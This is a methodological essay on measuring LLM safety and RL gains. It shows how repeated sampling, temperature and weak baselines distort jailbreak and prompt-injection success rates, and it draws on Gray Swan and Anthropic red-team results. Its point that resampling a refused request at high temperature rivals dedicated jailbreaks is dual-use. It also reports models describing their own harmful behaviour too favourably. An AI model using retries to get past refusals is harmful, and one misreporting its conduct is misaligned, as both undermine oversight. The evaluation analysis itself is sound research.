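Enough attempts can produce a high success rate for a weak attack, or even for a request with no attack applied. Junjie Chu and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), compared 17 attacks on eight models, with about 50 attempts per request. Their baseline was the unaltered request, which they sent once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study, the baseline had a success rate of 0.31.

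Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to that model 50 times each at temperature 2.0. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one of the 50 outputs counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 0.88, with a margin of 0.04, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. On these numbers, repeating each request 50 times did about as well as the best attack and better than most.

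The two studies used different judges, though Chouldechova and her co-authors expect the judges to mostly agree. The temperature also changed from the original baseline, along with the number of attempts. It was very high, and in a separate experiment the same researchers found that higher temperatures raise any-of-K rates even where one-shot rates stay flat. A judge that sometimes flags harmless answers also has 50 chances to do so. These are reasons not to treat 0.83 as a precise measure of the model's safety, but most of them would apply equally to an attack that gets 50 attempts.

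The authors recommend that anyone who introduces an attack with an any-of-K score show that it clearly beats plain resampling with the same K. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell how much of the score comes from the attack and how much from repeated attempts.

### Fewer samples at higher temperatures

A single study can also make unequal numbers of attempts across the settings of one model. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, repeatedly sent the same safety prompts to four models, collecting 100 outputs per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8. Broadwater collected fewer at higher temperatures to limit cost, reasoning that outputs vary more there, so fewer should be enough to reveal an occasional failure.

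This schedule builds a trend into an any-failure score, even if temperature makes no difference. Suppose every prompt fails 2 per cent of the time at every temperature. The share of prompts with at least one failure would be 87 per cent at temperature 0, 64 per cent at 0.5 and 33 per cent at 0.8. The model would seem to become much safer as its outputs became more random. The true risk per attempt would have to rise almost fivefold, to 9.6 per cent at temperature 0.8, for the score to stay at 87 per cent.

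An average failure rate would come out at about 2 per cent in all three conditions.

The same distinction applies to the paper's main claim, that evaluation with few samples "systematically underestimates operational risk". This is true of any-of-K rates, because three attempts will find fewer of the prompts that can fail than 100 attempts will, but it is not true of averages.

Taking only a few outputs per prompt does not bias the average failure rate, although it makes the typical prompt look safer than it is. With three outputs, a prompt that fails 2 per cent of the time will show no failures in 94 per cent of cases, so its estimated rate will be zero. In most of the remaining cases, one output fails and the estimate is 33 per cent. The many small underestimates and the few large overestimates cancel out when the researcher averages over prompts.

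In Broadwater's results with three outputs per prompt, the average failure rate was 14.4 per cent, and 81.7 per cent of the combinations of prompt and model showed no failure. If the risk had been spread evenly across combinations, only about 63 per cent would have shown none. The any-of-3 rate of 18.3 per cent is much closer to its lowest possible value, 14.4 per cent, than to its highest, 37 per cent. Most of the risk came from a minority of prompts that failed repeatedly, as one would expect at temperature 0, where a model tends to repeat itself.

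Broadwater's longer paper on the method, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), adds the perfect-prompt fraction, the share of prompts with no observed failures. This is 100 per cent minus the any-of-N rate, where N is the number of outputs per prompt. For every model, the fraction was lower with deep sampling than with three outputs. Any model with intermittent failures would show the same pattern. If every output has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the expected fraction is 94 per cent with three outputs per prompt and 13 per cent with 100.

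The measures in the two papers therefore differ in how they respond to the number of outputs:

| Measure | Effect of drawing more outputs per prompt |
|---|---|
| Average failure rate | None on average; the estimate becomes more precise |
| Average failure rate plotted against the number of outputs | The curve should be flat on average, with less noise towards the right |
| Perfect-prompt fraction | Falls |
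| Volatility (switching between refusal and compliance) | Rises if it counts prompts that ever switch; no change on average if it estimates the chance that two outputs disagree |
| Change in model rankings between one output and many | Noise in the one-output ranking causes some changes by itself |

The first paper reports that the estimated failure rate climbed from near zero with few outputs before it stabilised. A running average should climb like this only by chance, although a running count of prompts with any failure would. The longer paper describes the corresponding curve as already above zero with one output and then shifting until it settles, and says that shallow testing "may mischaracterize" the risk. This wording is easier to defend than the first paper's. The longer paper also compares results across temperatures, with each model having the same number of outputs at every temperature,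 so the schedule does not affect that comparison.

One contrast in the longer paper needs a different explanation. On the same 90 prompts at temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly equal safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989 with three outputs per prompt. With 100 outputs per prompt, their failure rates were 19.5 and 7.8 per cent. Part of the contrast arises because the safety score gives half credit for an evasive answer, which the failure rate counts as a full failure. But under the safety score's rules, Gemma gets about 0.88 on the larger set of outputs, ten points lower than on the smaller set. Chance in the smaller sample would explain a difference of about three points, so some other part of the procedure probably changed between the two runs.

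### The attempt curve for Claude Opus 4.5

Some developers now publish results for several values of K. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, includes the security company Gray Swan's tests of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. Gray Swan measured how often an attacker succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7, 33.6 and 63 per cent.

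If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success in every scenario, the success rates would be 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100. The measured rates are a little lower for ten attempts and much lower for 100, which suggests that some scenarios were far harder to break than others. A simple mixture fits well. If no attempt could succeed in 37 per cent of scenarios and each attempt in the others had a 7.5 per cent chance, the rates for one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7, 34 and 63 per cent. Other mixtures would also fit, including some in which an attempt would eventually succeed in the resistant scenarios after a few thousand tries.

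The attempts in this test came from a fixed pool of attacks that people had already used successfully against several models. The system card also reports a test on coding tasks with an *adaptive* attacker, which adjusts its next attempt based on earlier results. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking (additional reasoning before the model answers), the attacker succeeded in 0.3 per cent of cases when it had one attempt and in 10 per cent when it had 200.

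Adaptive attempts are not independent, so the any-of-K formula does not apply to them. An attacker that learns from its failures becomes more likely to succeed over time. But a long run of failures also suggests that the scenario is hard and the next attempt will probably fail too. If the attempts were independent and equally risky, a 0.3 per cent chance per attempt would become about 45 per cent over 200 attempts. The observed 10 per cent is well below this, so differences between scenarios seem to have outweighed whatever the attacker learned.

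The number of attempts also changes how large an improvement looks. In the same coding test, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 17.7 per cent of cases with one attempt and 70 per cent with 200. Opus 4.5 therefore appears about 60 times safer with one attempt and seven times safer with 200.

A VentureBeat news report mixed up such figures. It presented 4.7, 33.6 and 63 per cent as results from the adaptive coding test, and stated that Sonnet 4.5 had reached 70 per cent in coding "at the same thresholds". The 63 per cent comes from 100 attempts with the fixed pool, and the 70 per cent from 200 attempts by the adaptive attacker, so a reader who compared them would wrongly see little progress. The matching figures in the coding test are 10 per cent for the other model and 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

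### How many attempts an attacker gets

The usual defence of any-of-K scores is that real attackers try again after a refusal, since retrying takes almost no effort and they need only one success. VentureBeat adds that a phishing campaign may reach millions of people once each, while a group working for a government may try thousands of variations on a single target. The one-shot rate is the natural measure for the phishing campaign, and the any-of-K rate with a large K is the natural measure for the government group.

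Anthropic is more cautious about large values of K in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It gave its adaptive attacker 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests, but describes this as deliberately generous. Attackers outside the laboratory usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Both arguments are about which K is realistic, and neither justifies giving one arm more attempts than the other. If attackers can retry, they can do so against both the old and new models, and with both the old and new attacks. A study could justify unequal numbers only if the arms differ in how many attempts an attacker can make, for example if one defence locks an account after five refusals. The limit is then part of the defence, and the study should report it that way.

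The choice of K also affects how well a test can separate the arms. With very many attempts, most models' failure rates may approach 100 per cent, and with very few, the safest models' rates may all be near zero. A difference that is plain at one value of K can therefore be hidden at another.

### Reporting the whole curve

The best fix is to report the any-of-K rate in every arm, for every K from one up to the number of outputs. Readers can then choose the K that matches the attacker they are worried about and see whether the curves cross.

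When outputs are independent, researchers draw the same number for each prompt in each arm and keep the judge's verdict on every one. They apply the unbiased formula to each prompt at each k, then average over the prompts. They compute error bars by resampling prompts or families of prompts, as they would for an average. If an existing study has 392 outputs per prompt in one arm and 20 in the other, the two curves are comparable only up to k = 20, because the second arm has no data beyond that.

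When there is no room for a full curve, the two most useful numbers are the share of all attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success. Anthropic reports both for its adaptive tests in the Opus 5 card, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the coding test, attacks on Claude Mythos 5, another of the company's models, succeeded in 0.45 per cent of attempts without extra safeguards and 0.41 per cent with them, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 of 40 to 11. Each condition had 8,000 attempts, so roughly 36 successes in eight scenarios became 33 successes in 11. Reporting only one measure would have hidden this difference. Counts this small could easily differ by chance, though, and they don't show that the safeguards did any harm.

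The two measures together also show how successes are spread across scenarios. In a test of computer use, 0.39 per cent of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without extended thinking or extra safeguards. If the risks had been equal and independent, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in seven or eight of the 14 scenarios, but all the successes came from one. A developer who knows this can look for a specific weakness, whereas the same average spread over all 14 scenarios would suggest a general one.

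A comparison with unequal numbers of attempts can still support a conclusion if the model that faced more attempts has the lower attack success rate. On another prompt injection benchmark in the same card, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, while attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2 per cent of cases. The chance of at least one success can't fall as attempts are added, so the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 must be 2 per cent or lower (it was 0.2 per cent). If the 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 had been higher than Sol's single-attempt rate, the comparison would not have shown which model was safer.

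Order matters in adaptive attacks, and averaging over all possible groups of k attempts would mix early attempts with later ones that built on them. The right curve shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker has succeeded by the first attempt, the second, the third and so on. To draw it, researchers need to record which attempt first succeeded in each scenario. Stopping an attack at its first success doesn't affect this curve, but it inflates the share of attempts that succeeded, for the same reason that sampling until the first failure inflates a failure rate.

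Few published studies let readers reconstruct any of this. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they release. They ran new experiments because the logged data from earlier work was not enough.

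## Different temperatures and decoding settings

Two arms can use the same prompts and number of attempts but sample tokens differently. One model may run at temperature 0 and the other at temperature 1, or both may be set to 0 but the setting takes effect in only one. These differences can favor either arm, and sometimes they hardly matter.

### How temperature changes the output

Before each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

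*probability of token i = exp(z(i)/T) / (sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all tokens j)*

Here z(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature. A low temperature magnifies the gaps between scores, so the top token gets most of the probability. A high temperature shrinks the gaps. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software always picks the top token at that setting.

Suppose a model has read a harmful request and can begin its reply with only three tokens: "Sorry" (score 2), "Sure" (score 1) and "Hmm" (score 0). Suppose also that "Sure" always leads to compliance and the other two never do.

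| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Hmm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Compliance rises from 0 to 31 per cent as the temperature goes up. If "Sure" and "Sorry" swapped scores, compliance would fall from 100 to 51 per cent. In general, a small increase in temperature makes a token more likely if its score is below the average score, weighted by the current probabilities, and less likely if it is above.

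The effect can also reverse as temperature rises, because a real vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that make no sense in a given place. If 10,000 nonsense tokens, each with a score of −12, replaced "Hmm", compliance would rise from 12 per cent at temperature 0.5 to 27 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 2 it would drop to 6 per cent, because 85 per cent of replies would begin with nonsense.

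Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the model samples one. *Top-k* keeps the k most likely tokens, and *top-p* keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 0.5 with a top-p of 0.8, "Sorry" alone reaches the threshold, so the model in the three-token example would never comply. Without top-p, it would comply 12 per cent of the time at the same temperature.

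### Greedy decoding and sampling estimate different things

A greedy test (temperature 0) measures the share of prompts on which the model's top choices lead to a failure. A sampled test measures how often failures occur when tokens are drawn at random from the model's distribution. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of complying with each request, and the first token decides between a single refusal and a single compliant reply. The greedy failure rate is then 0 and the sampled rate is 30 per cent. If the chance is 70 per cent, the greedy rate is 100 per cent and the sampled rate is 70 per cent. Testing the same model under both settings can therefore show a gap in either direction.

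Greedy decoding does not reliably show what a model usually does. It picks the most likely token at each step, which may not produce the most common kind of answer. For example, a model might begin with "Sure" 30 per cent of the time, "Sorry" 25 per cent, "I" 25 per cent and "Unfortunately" 20 per cent, and comply only after "Sure". It would refuse 70 per cent of the time when sampled but comply under greedy decoding.

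When researchers find zero failures under greedy decoding, any upper bound they calculate from that count applies only to the greedy failure rate. The same model might fail on a fifth of its sampled outputs.

Greedy test results vary less from run to run, which helps a developer check whether a code change altered the model's behavior. But if the public will use the model with sampling, the sampled failure rate is more relevant to a safety claim.

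### What researchers have measured

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose five responses did not all get the same label.

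| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Labels changed more often at higher temperatures, but the models did not become more compliant. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0 per cent, while the label counts elsewhere in the paper imply an average of about 6 per cent over all four temperatures. More label changes do not necessarily mean more failures, because a label can change between refusal and partial compliance without the model ever complying fully.

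Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherent text at temperature 1.0 and so failed to engage with the requests. This is plausible because the study switched off top-k and top-p, which would otherwise have removed some of the unlikely tokens. Alternatively, compliance may have been the most likely response to many borderline prompts, in which case a higher temperature would make it less frequent. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

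Even with greedy decoding, which should give the same response every time, Llama produced five identical texts for only 73.4 per cent of prompts and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6 per cent, probably because of small rounding differences when the hardware processes requests in batches. The judge also added some noise, since it ran at its default temperature of 1.0. It gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts for which all five Qwen 2.5 responses were identical. A comparison should therefore also hold the judge's temperature fixed.

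Larsen recommends one response per prompt for greedy decoding and more at higher temperatures, because single responses matched the majority label less often at higher temperatures. For Llama, agreement fell from 98.7 per cent at temperature 0 to 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.0. The advice is sensible for labelling individual prompts, but the majority label does not show how often a prompt fails. A prompt that fails 40 per cent of the time would still be labelled safe. Using more responses at higher temperatures would also bias any comparison of any-of-K scores across temperatures, as would Broadwater's opposite schedule.

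Chouldechova and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of temperature from the effect of repeated attempts. They re-examined an attack by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who had drawn outputs from 49 decoding settings and reported that some settings made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova's team gave two Llama 2 chat models the same 100 harmful prompts and drew 49 outputs per prompt from every setting, adding temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0 to the original range.

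The one-shot rate stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as temperature, top-k or top-p increased. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero on others. These changes roughly cancelled in the average, but a small chance per attempt adds up over 49 attempts.

Suppose that at a low temperature a model always complies with 20 per cent of prompts and never complies with the rest. Its one-shot compliance rate and its any-of-49 rate (the share of prompts it complies with at least once in 49 samples) are then both 20 per cent. If a higher temperature changes the chance of compliance to 88 per cent for the first group of prompts and 3 per cent for the rest, the one-shot rate is still 20 per cent, but the any-of-49 rate rises to about 82 per cent.

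A higher temperature raised one-shot rates of harmful compliance in some models tested in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared their own safety-training method, AltTrain, with an earlier one, STAR-1, on five sizes of a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They ran the models once at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 1.0, and averaged the rates over six sets of prompts.

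| Model size (billions of parameters) | STAR-1 at 0 | STAR-1 at 1.0 | AltTrain at 0 | AltTrain at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18.8% | 24.6% | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| 7 | 21.3% | 22.9% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| 8 | 17.6% | 17.0% | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| 14 | 19.1% | 19.8% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| 32 | 22.6% (see below) | 22.6% | 3.7% | 4.9% |

For the smallest model with AltTrain, harmfulness nearly tripled. For the 14-billion-parameter model it barely changed under either method, and for the 8-billion-parameter model with STAR-1 it fell slightly. AltTrain was safer than STAR-1 at every size and both temperatures, so the choice of temperature does not affect the paper's main conclusion.

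Mismatched temperatures would have changed the measured improvement considerably, though. For the smallest model, AltTrain's advantage is 14.3 points when both methods run at temperature 0 and 12.5 points when both run at 1.0. With AltTrain at 0 and STAR-1 at 1.0, the advantage would be 20.1 points, and with the settings reversed it would be 6.7.

Together, these studies found that a higher temperature can raise one-shot failure rates, lower them or leave them unchanged, so researchers can't correct a mismatched comparison by assuming that the condition with the higher temperature looks less safe.

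### Studies that mixed settings

According to In and colleagues, every run in their main table used temperature 0, but the harmfulness scores for the 32-billion-parameter STAR-1 model seem to have been copied from their table of results at temperature 1.0. The scores are identical to the averages in that table. They include 11.6 and 10.2 per cent on two sets of exactly 100 prompts, where a single run can only give a whole-number percentage. AltTrain's advantage over STAR-1 at this size is 18.9 points as printed and 17.7 points when both are measured at temperature 1.0, so the mismatch has little effect on the comparison.

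Mixed settings can also be a deliberate choice. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, hid the fragments in long texts and tested whether 15 models would piece them together and comply. They ran the six open models at their developers' recommended temperatures, from 0.6 to 1.0, and the nine closed models at temperature 0.

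The paper's main finding holds despite the different settings across models, because it compares each model's responses to fragmented and explicit requests, and the settings stayed fixed within each model. Without any surrounding text, the models avoided harmful compliance in 99.9 per cent of cases when the request was explicit and in 55.6 per cent when it was fragmented. The 95 per cent interval for the gap is 40.4 to 48.4 percentage points.

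On the fragmented requests without surrounding text, the open models' scores average about 66 per cent and the closed models' about 49 per cent. Fu and colleagues do not claim that open models are safer, but a reader could easily work out these averages and draw that conclusion. Differences in decoding may account for part of the 17-point gap. But the closed models' scores ranged from 8 to 85 per cent at the same nominal setting, so differences between the models clearly matter a great deal too.

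A mismatch in decoding settings is harder to judge when a study compares two kinds of output from one model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models (counting different reasoning settings separately) how often they would do things such as lie under pressure, then compared the answers with measured behavior. They collected the self-descriptions at temperature 0 but measured behavior by repeated sampling, with one set of agent tests at temperature 0.7.

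Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that this can shift the level of the predictions but consider it harmless for their correlations. They are mostly right, because a correlation does not change if every measured rate rises by the same amount, although it could change if temperature affected some situations more than others. Their central argument is also safer than one based on a single correlation, because it compares two sets of answers, both collected at temperature 0, with the same behavior. Questions about the model itself had a correlation of 0.24 with its behavior, and the same questions about AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.28.

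The claim that models understate their harmful behavior depends more on the measurement method. Direct self-reports were on average 19 percentage points below the measured rates, and that comparison does mix the two decoding settings. Suppose a model would answer "0 per cent" six times out of ten and "50 per cent" the other four times. Its average answer would be 20 per cent, but greedy decoding would give 0. In other cases greedy decoding could overstate the average, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

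A second comparison in the paper avoids this problem because both sets of answers were sampled at temperature 0. For behaviors where a high rate is harmful, answers about the model itself were 15 points lower than answers about a generic agent, with an interval from 11 to 19 points. This is better evidence that models describe themselves too favorably.

### Settings that cannot be matched

Some developers do not let users choose the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) encountered this restriction when testing 38 models on graduate economics problems at a nominal temperature of 0. According to Microsoft's documentation, which the paper cites, OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the setting. A request sent directly to OpenAI that specifies a temperature returns an error.

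The study instead used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies that host the models. In June 2026, Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a request through OpenRouter with the temperature set to 1.5. The service accepted the request without an error, and the model answered normally. Akimitsu concludes that OpenRouter silently dropped the setting and the model used its default. The test shows only that the request went through, but the conclusion fits the documentation.

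DeepSeek's documentation is more explicit about R1, stating that setting a temperature causes no error and has no effect. Akimitsu sent R1 the same problem twice with the temperature set to 0 and got the same answer with different reasoning. One run used about 13 per cent more reasoning tokens than the other. This alone is weak evidence that the setting has no effect, because the outputs of the models in Larsen's study also varied at temperature 0 when the setting did apply. A stronger test would be to send one prompt many times at 0 and many times at a high temperature. If the outputs vary equally in both batches, the setting probably does nothing.

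A methods section can therefore state a temperature that the model never used. Fu and colleagues list temperature 0 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but they accessed both models through OpenRouter, which may not have applied the setting. Blandfort and Pawar also used OpenRouter, and their models included GPT-5.5. If OpenRouter dropped the setting there too, GPT-5.5's self-descriptions were not generated with greedy decoding.

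Limits on output length cause similar problems. In Akimitsu's pilot, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off Gemini 3.1 Pro on three of six calls because its hidden reasoning counted towards the limit. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent sometimes produced over 20,000 tokens and still finished, because its reasoning did not count towards the limit. The limit can also vary between requests to the same model. One company hosting R1 stopped responses at about 4,000 tokens, and another at about 16,000.

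Akimitsu raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, avoided hosts with low limits where possible, and reran any response that got cut off. In a safety test, a response that stops before the model reaches its answer often contains nothing harmful. A low limit could therefore make a model that reasons at length look safer than it is.

### Equal temperatures and unequal randomness

Even at the same temperature, one model's outputs may vary much more than another's. The softmax formula depends on the gaps between scores, and two models may score tokens on different scales. If one model gives the three example tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0 and another gives them 4, 2 and 0, the first will produce "Sure" 24.5 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and the second 11.7 per cent. The second would need a temperature of 2 to match the first. Safety training can also change the gaps, so the same problem can arise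 when comparing one model before and after training.

Larsen's results are consistent with such a difference. At temperature 0, about 5 per cent of prompts changed label for both Gemma and Llama. At temperature 1.0, the share was 12.6 per cent for Gemma and 23.6 per cent for Llama. The number of borderline prompts may also have differed between the models, so label changes are only a rough measure of randomness.

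Llama's greater variability at a shared temperature is not an estimator mismatch, because an identical model in both arms would still have the same expected score. If users will run both models at temperature 1, that variability is part of how Llama behaves and belongs in the comparison. But a study at a single temperature cannot show that one model would be safer at every temperature.

### Choosing the settings

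If a study makes a claim about what users will encounter, it should run each model at its deployment settings, even if these differ. If one developer fixes the temperature at 0.7 and another at 1, those settings are part of the two products, just as a limit on repeated attempts is part of a defence. The conclusion then applies to the products, and may not hold for someone who downloads a model and changes its settings. Using deployment settings also differs from tuning each arm for its best result, which raises the separate issue of how much effort went into the baseline.

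Researchers should add a run at shared settings where the models allow it. Temperature 1 with top-k and top-p switched off is a natural choice, because it samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. If the products score differently at their own settings but the models score alike at shared settings, decoding is a likely reason for the difference.

A sensitivity run then repeats some of the prompts at a second temperature in both arms, with the same number of outputs as before, to measure how much the gap between the arms changes. Because this change combines four measurements instead of two, its sampling error is about 1.4 times that of the gap, so a small run may miss a real change.

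If one model's temperature is fixed, researchers can still vary the other's. Suppose the fixed model fails on 6 per cent of prompts, and the other fails on 12, 14 and 15 per cent at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. With large enough samples, researchers can conclude that the fixed model is safer at every setting tested without matching the temperatures exactly. If the other model's failure rates instead ranged from 4 to 15 per cent, the comparison would depend on the temperature at which people use that model.

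## Baselines run under weaker conditions than the new method

In a before-and-after study, researchers test a model, train it and test it again. Sometimes they test the trained model under more favorable conditions than the starting model. The prompt may be clearer, the program that reads the answers may find more of them, the limit on output length may be higher, or the researchers may have spent longer tuning the settings. The reported effect of training then includes gains that came from the test conditions.

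### Splitting a reported gain

Let S(model, settings) be a model's expected score under given test settings. If a study tests the old model under old settings and the new model under new settings, then

*reported gain = [S(new model, new settings) − S(old model, new settings)] + [S(old model, new settings) − S(old model, old settings)]*

The first bracket is the *model effect* and the second is the *settings effect*. Separating them takes one score that this study does not have, that of the old model under the new settings. Suppose that someone runs all four combinations on a mathematics test:

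| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 64% |
| New model | 66% | 70% |

The study reports a gain of 20 points, from 50 to 70 per cent. By the formula, 6 of these come from training and 14 from the settings. It is equally valid to apply the training first, in which case training adds 16 points and the settings add 4. The two splits disagree because training and settings partly fix the same weakness, such as writing the final answer where the scoring program does not check, so whichever is applied first leaves less for the other to add. If the new model had scored 56 per cent under the old settings, both splits would give 6 points to training and 14 to the settings.

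A study can also run both models under the old settings and report 16 points. That comparison passes the same-model test and correctly describes what training does under those settings. But it is weak evidence that the model got better at mathematics, because changing the settings would have given the old model 14 points without any training.

### Seven reinforcement learning papers

In 2025 several teams reported large gains from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, even when the rewards were random.

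In their essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Without rerunning the models, they compared the accuracy each paper reported for its starting model with the figure in the developer's official release or in a standardised re-evaluation, and found that most papers had reported a much lower baseline. They suspected several causes: answer formats, weak parsers (programs that extract the answer from the text), unsuitable temperatures, short output limits and prompts without worked examples.

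*Spurious Rewards* reported a baseline of 49.4 per cent, but the standardised baseline was 64.3 per cent. Two other papers that tested the same model on MATH-500 reported 63.6 and 64.8 per cent. The table compares the standardised baseline with the trained models' scores from the version of the paper that Chandak and colleagues examined.

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Score after training | Lead over a 64.3% baseline (points) |
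|---|---|---|---|
| Using the right answer format | 16.4 | 65.8% | 1.5 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 | 74.0% | 9.7 |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2% | 13.9 |

Graphcore Research made a rougher version of this adjustment in a note that shares the paper's title, and concluded that several of the gains almost disappeared. The adjustment also reduces the gain from random rewards relative to the gain from correct ones, from about three quarters in the original figures to less than half.

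Sometimes most of a reported gain remains after a low baseline is corrected. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reported that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent on MATH-500. The gain is still about 22 points when measured from the model's standardised baseline of 51.7 per cent.

Chandak and colleagues say that in quite a few cases the trained model scored below a properly run baseline. *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of their essay, describes one such case and a similar one. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* rewarded a model for being confident, but the starting model did better than the trained one on a set of school mathematics problems when the starting model used the usual answer format. *Learning to Reason without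 External Rewards* used a similar reward, and its trained model did not beat the starting model's official score.

That official score came from a *few-shot* prompt, which includes some worked examples, whereas some of the trained models answered without examples. Chandak and colleagues conceded that the comparison is not fully fair, but argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

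### Would a better test raise both scores?

A reader of the essay objected that its figures had two possible explanations. The better test setup might raise the starting model's score but not the trained model's, which would make the reported gains mostly illusory. Or it might add about 15 points to both models' scores, which would mean the gains were real but both scores were too low. Running both models under the better setup would show which explanation is right.

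Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They also accepted the reader's milder conclusion that the papers gave too little evidence for confidence in their claims, which does not mean the claims are false. In the two-by-two table, the essay supplied the old model's score under the new settings, but nobody had the new model's score under those settings.

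The models became available. The one-example paper lists its model as open source, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) ran experiments on a trained model from *Spurious Rewards*.

Other results suggest that, with random rewards, a better setup is unlikely to raise both models' scores equally. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training and also tested the starting model without its *chat template*, the markers that normally wrap a user's message. The model trained on random rewards largely rose to the level that the starting model had already reached without the template. To gain 15 points from a better setup as well, the trained model would have to improve on a score that the starting model reached only after its own gain from that setup. That is possible, but a simpler reading is that training taught the model to cope with a template that had been lowering its score.

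Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared published scores for seven trained models with their own standardised runs. The published score was higher in eight of the 14 comparisons and lower in six, and on average was about 2 points higher. Standardising the test therefore did not generally raise the trained models' scores. But these were different models from the ones in the essay, and their developers may already have tuned the tests well.

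Shao and colleagues argue that the random-reward gains come from amplifying habits the model already had, and they warn that such gains on Qwen models may not reflect "genuine capability improvements". Why the training works is still in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations, one of which is that the model had seen many of the test problems before.

### A controlled re-evaluation

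Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) produced the standardised baselines used in the essay, in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran starting and trained models on the same hardware, with the same software and the same method of extracting answers, which was not possible in the essay for the different group of models it covered. They repeated the small tests ten times and the larger ones three times, tuned the sampling settings for each model and used suitable prompt templates.

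One group of models started from a small version of DeepSeek's R1, which already reasoned at length. Most of this group's gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues measured them again. The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points on several tests. Open-RS3 had a published score of 46.7 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7 per cent for Open-RS3 and 28.7 for the model it started from. Tu and colleagues, working separately, measured 30.9 for Open-RS3. Of the R1-based models in the Hochlehnert study, only DeepScaleR clearly improved across the tests.

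The second group started from base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and its gains held up. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3 per cent, and three versions of it trained with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5 and 79.4 per cent. The paper's abstract describes the improvements from reinforcement learning as modest and far below earlier claims, which fits the first group better than the second.

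The developer's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 82.9 per cent. The three trained versions therefore scored 12 to 15 points above the base model but 3 to 6 points below the instruction-tuned one. Both comparisons are fair. The first shows whether this training improves a base model, but the second matters more to someone choosing a method because it shows whether the training beats the ordinary alternative.

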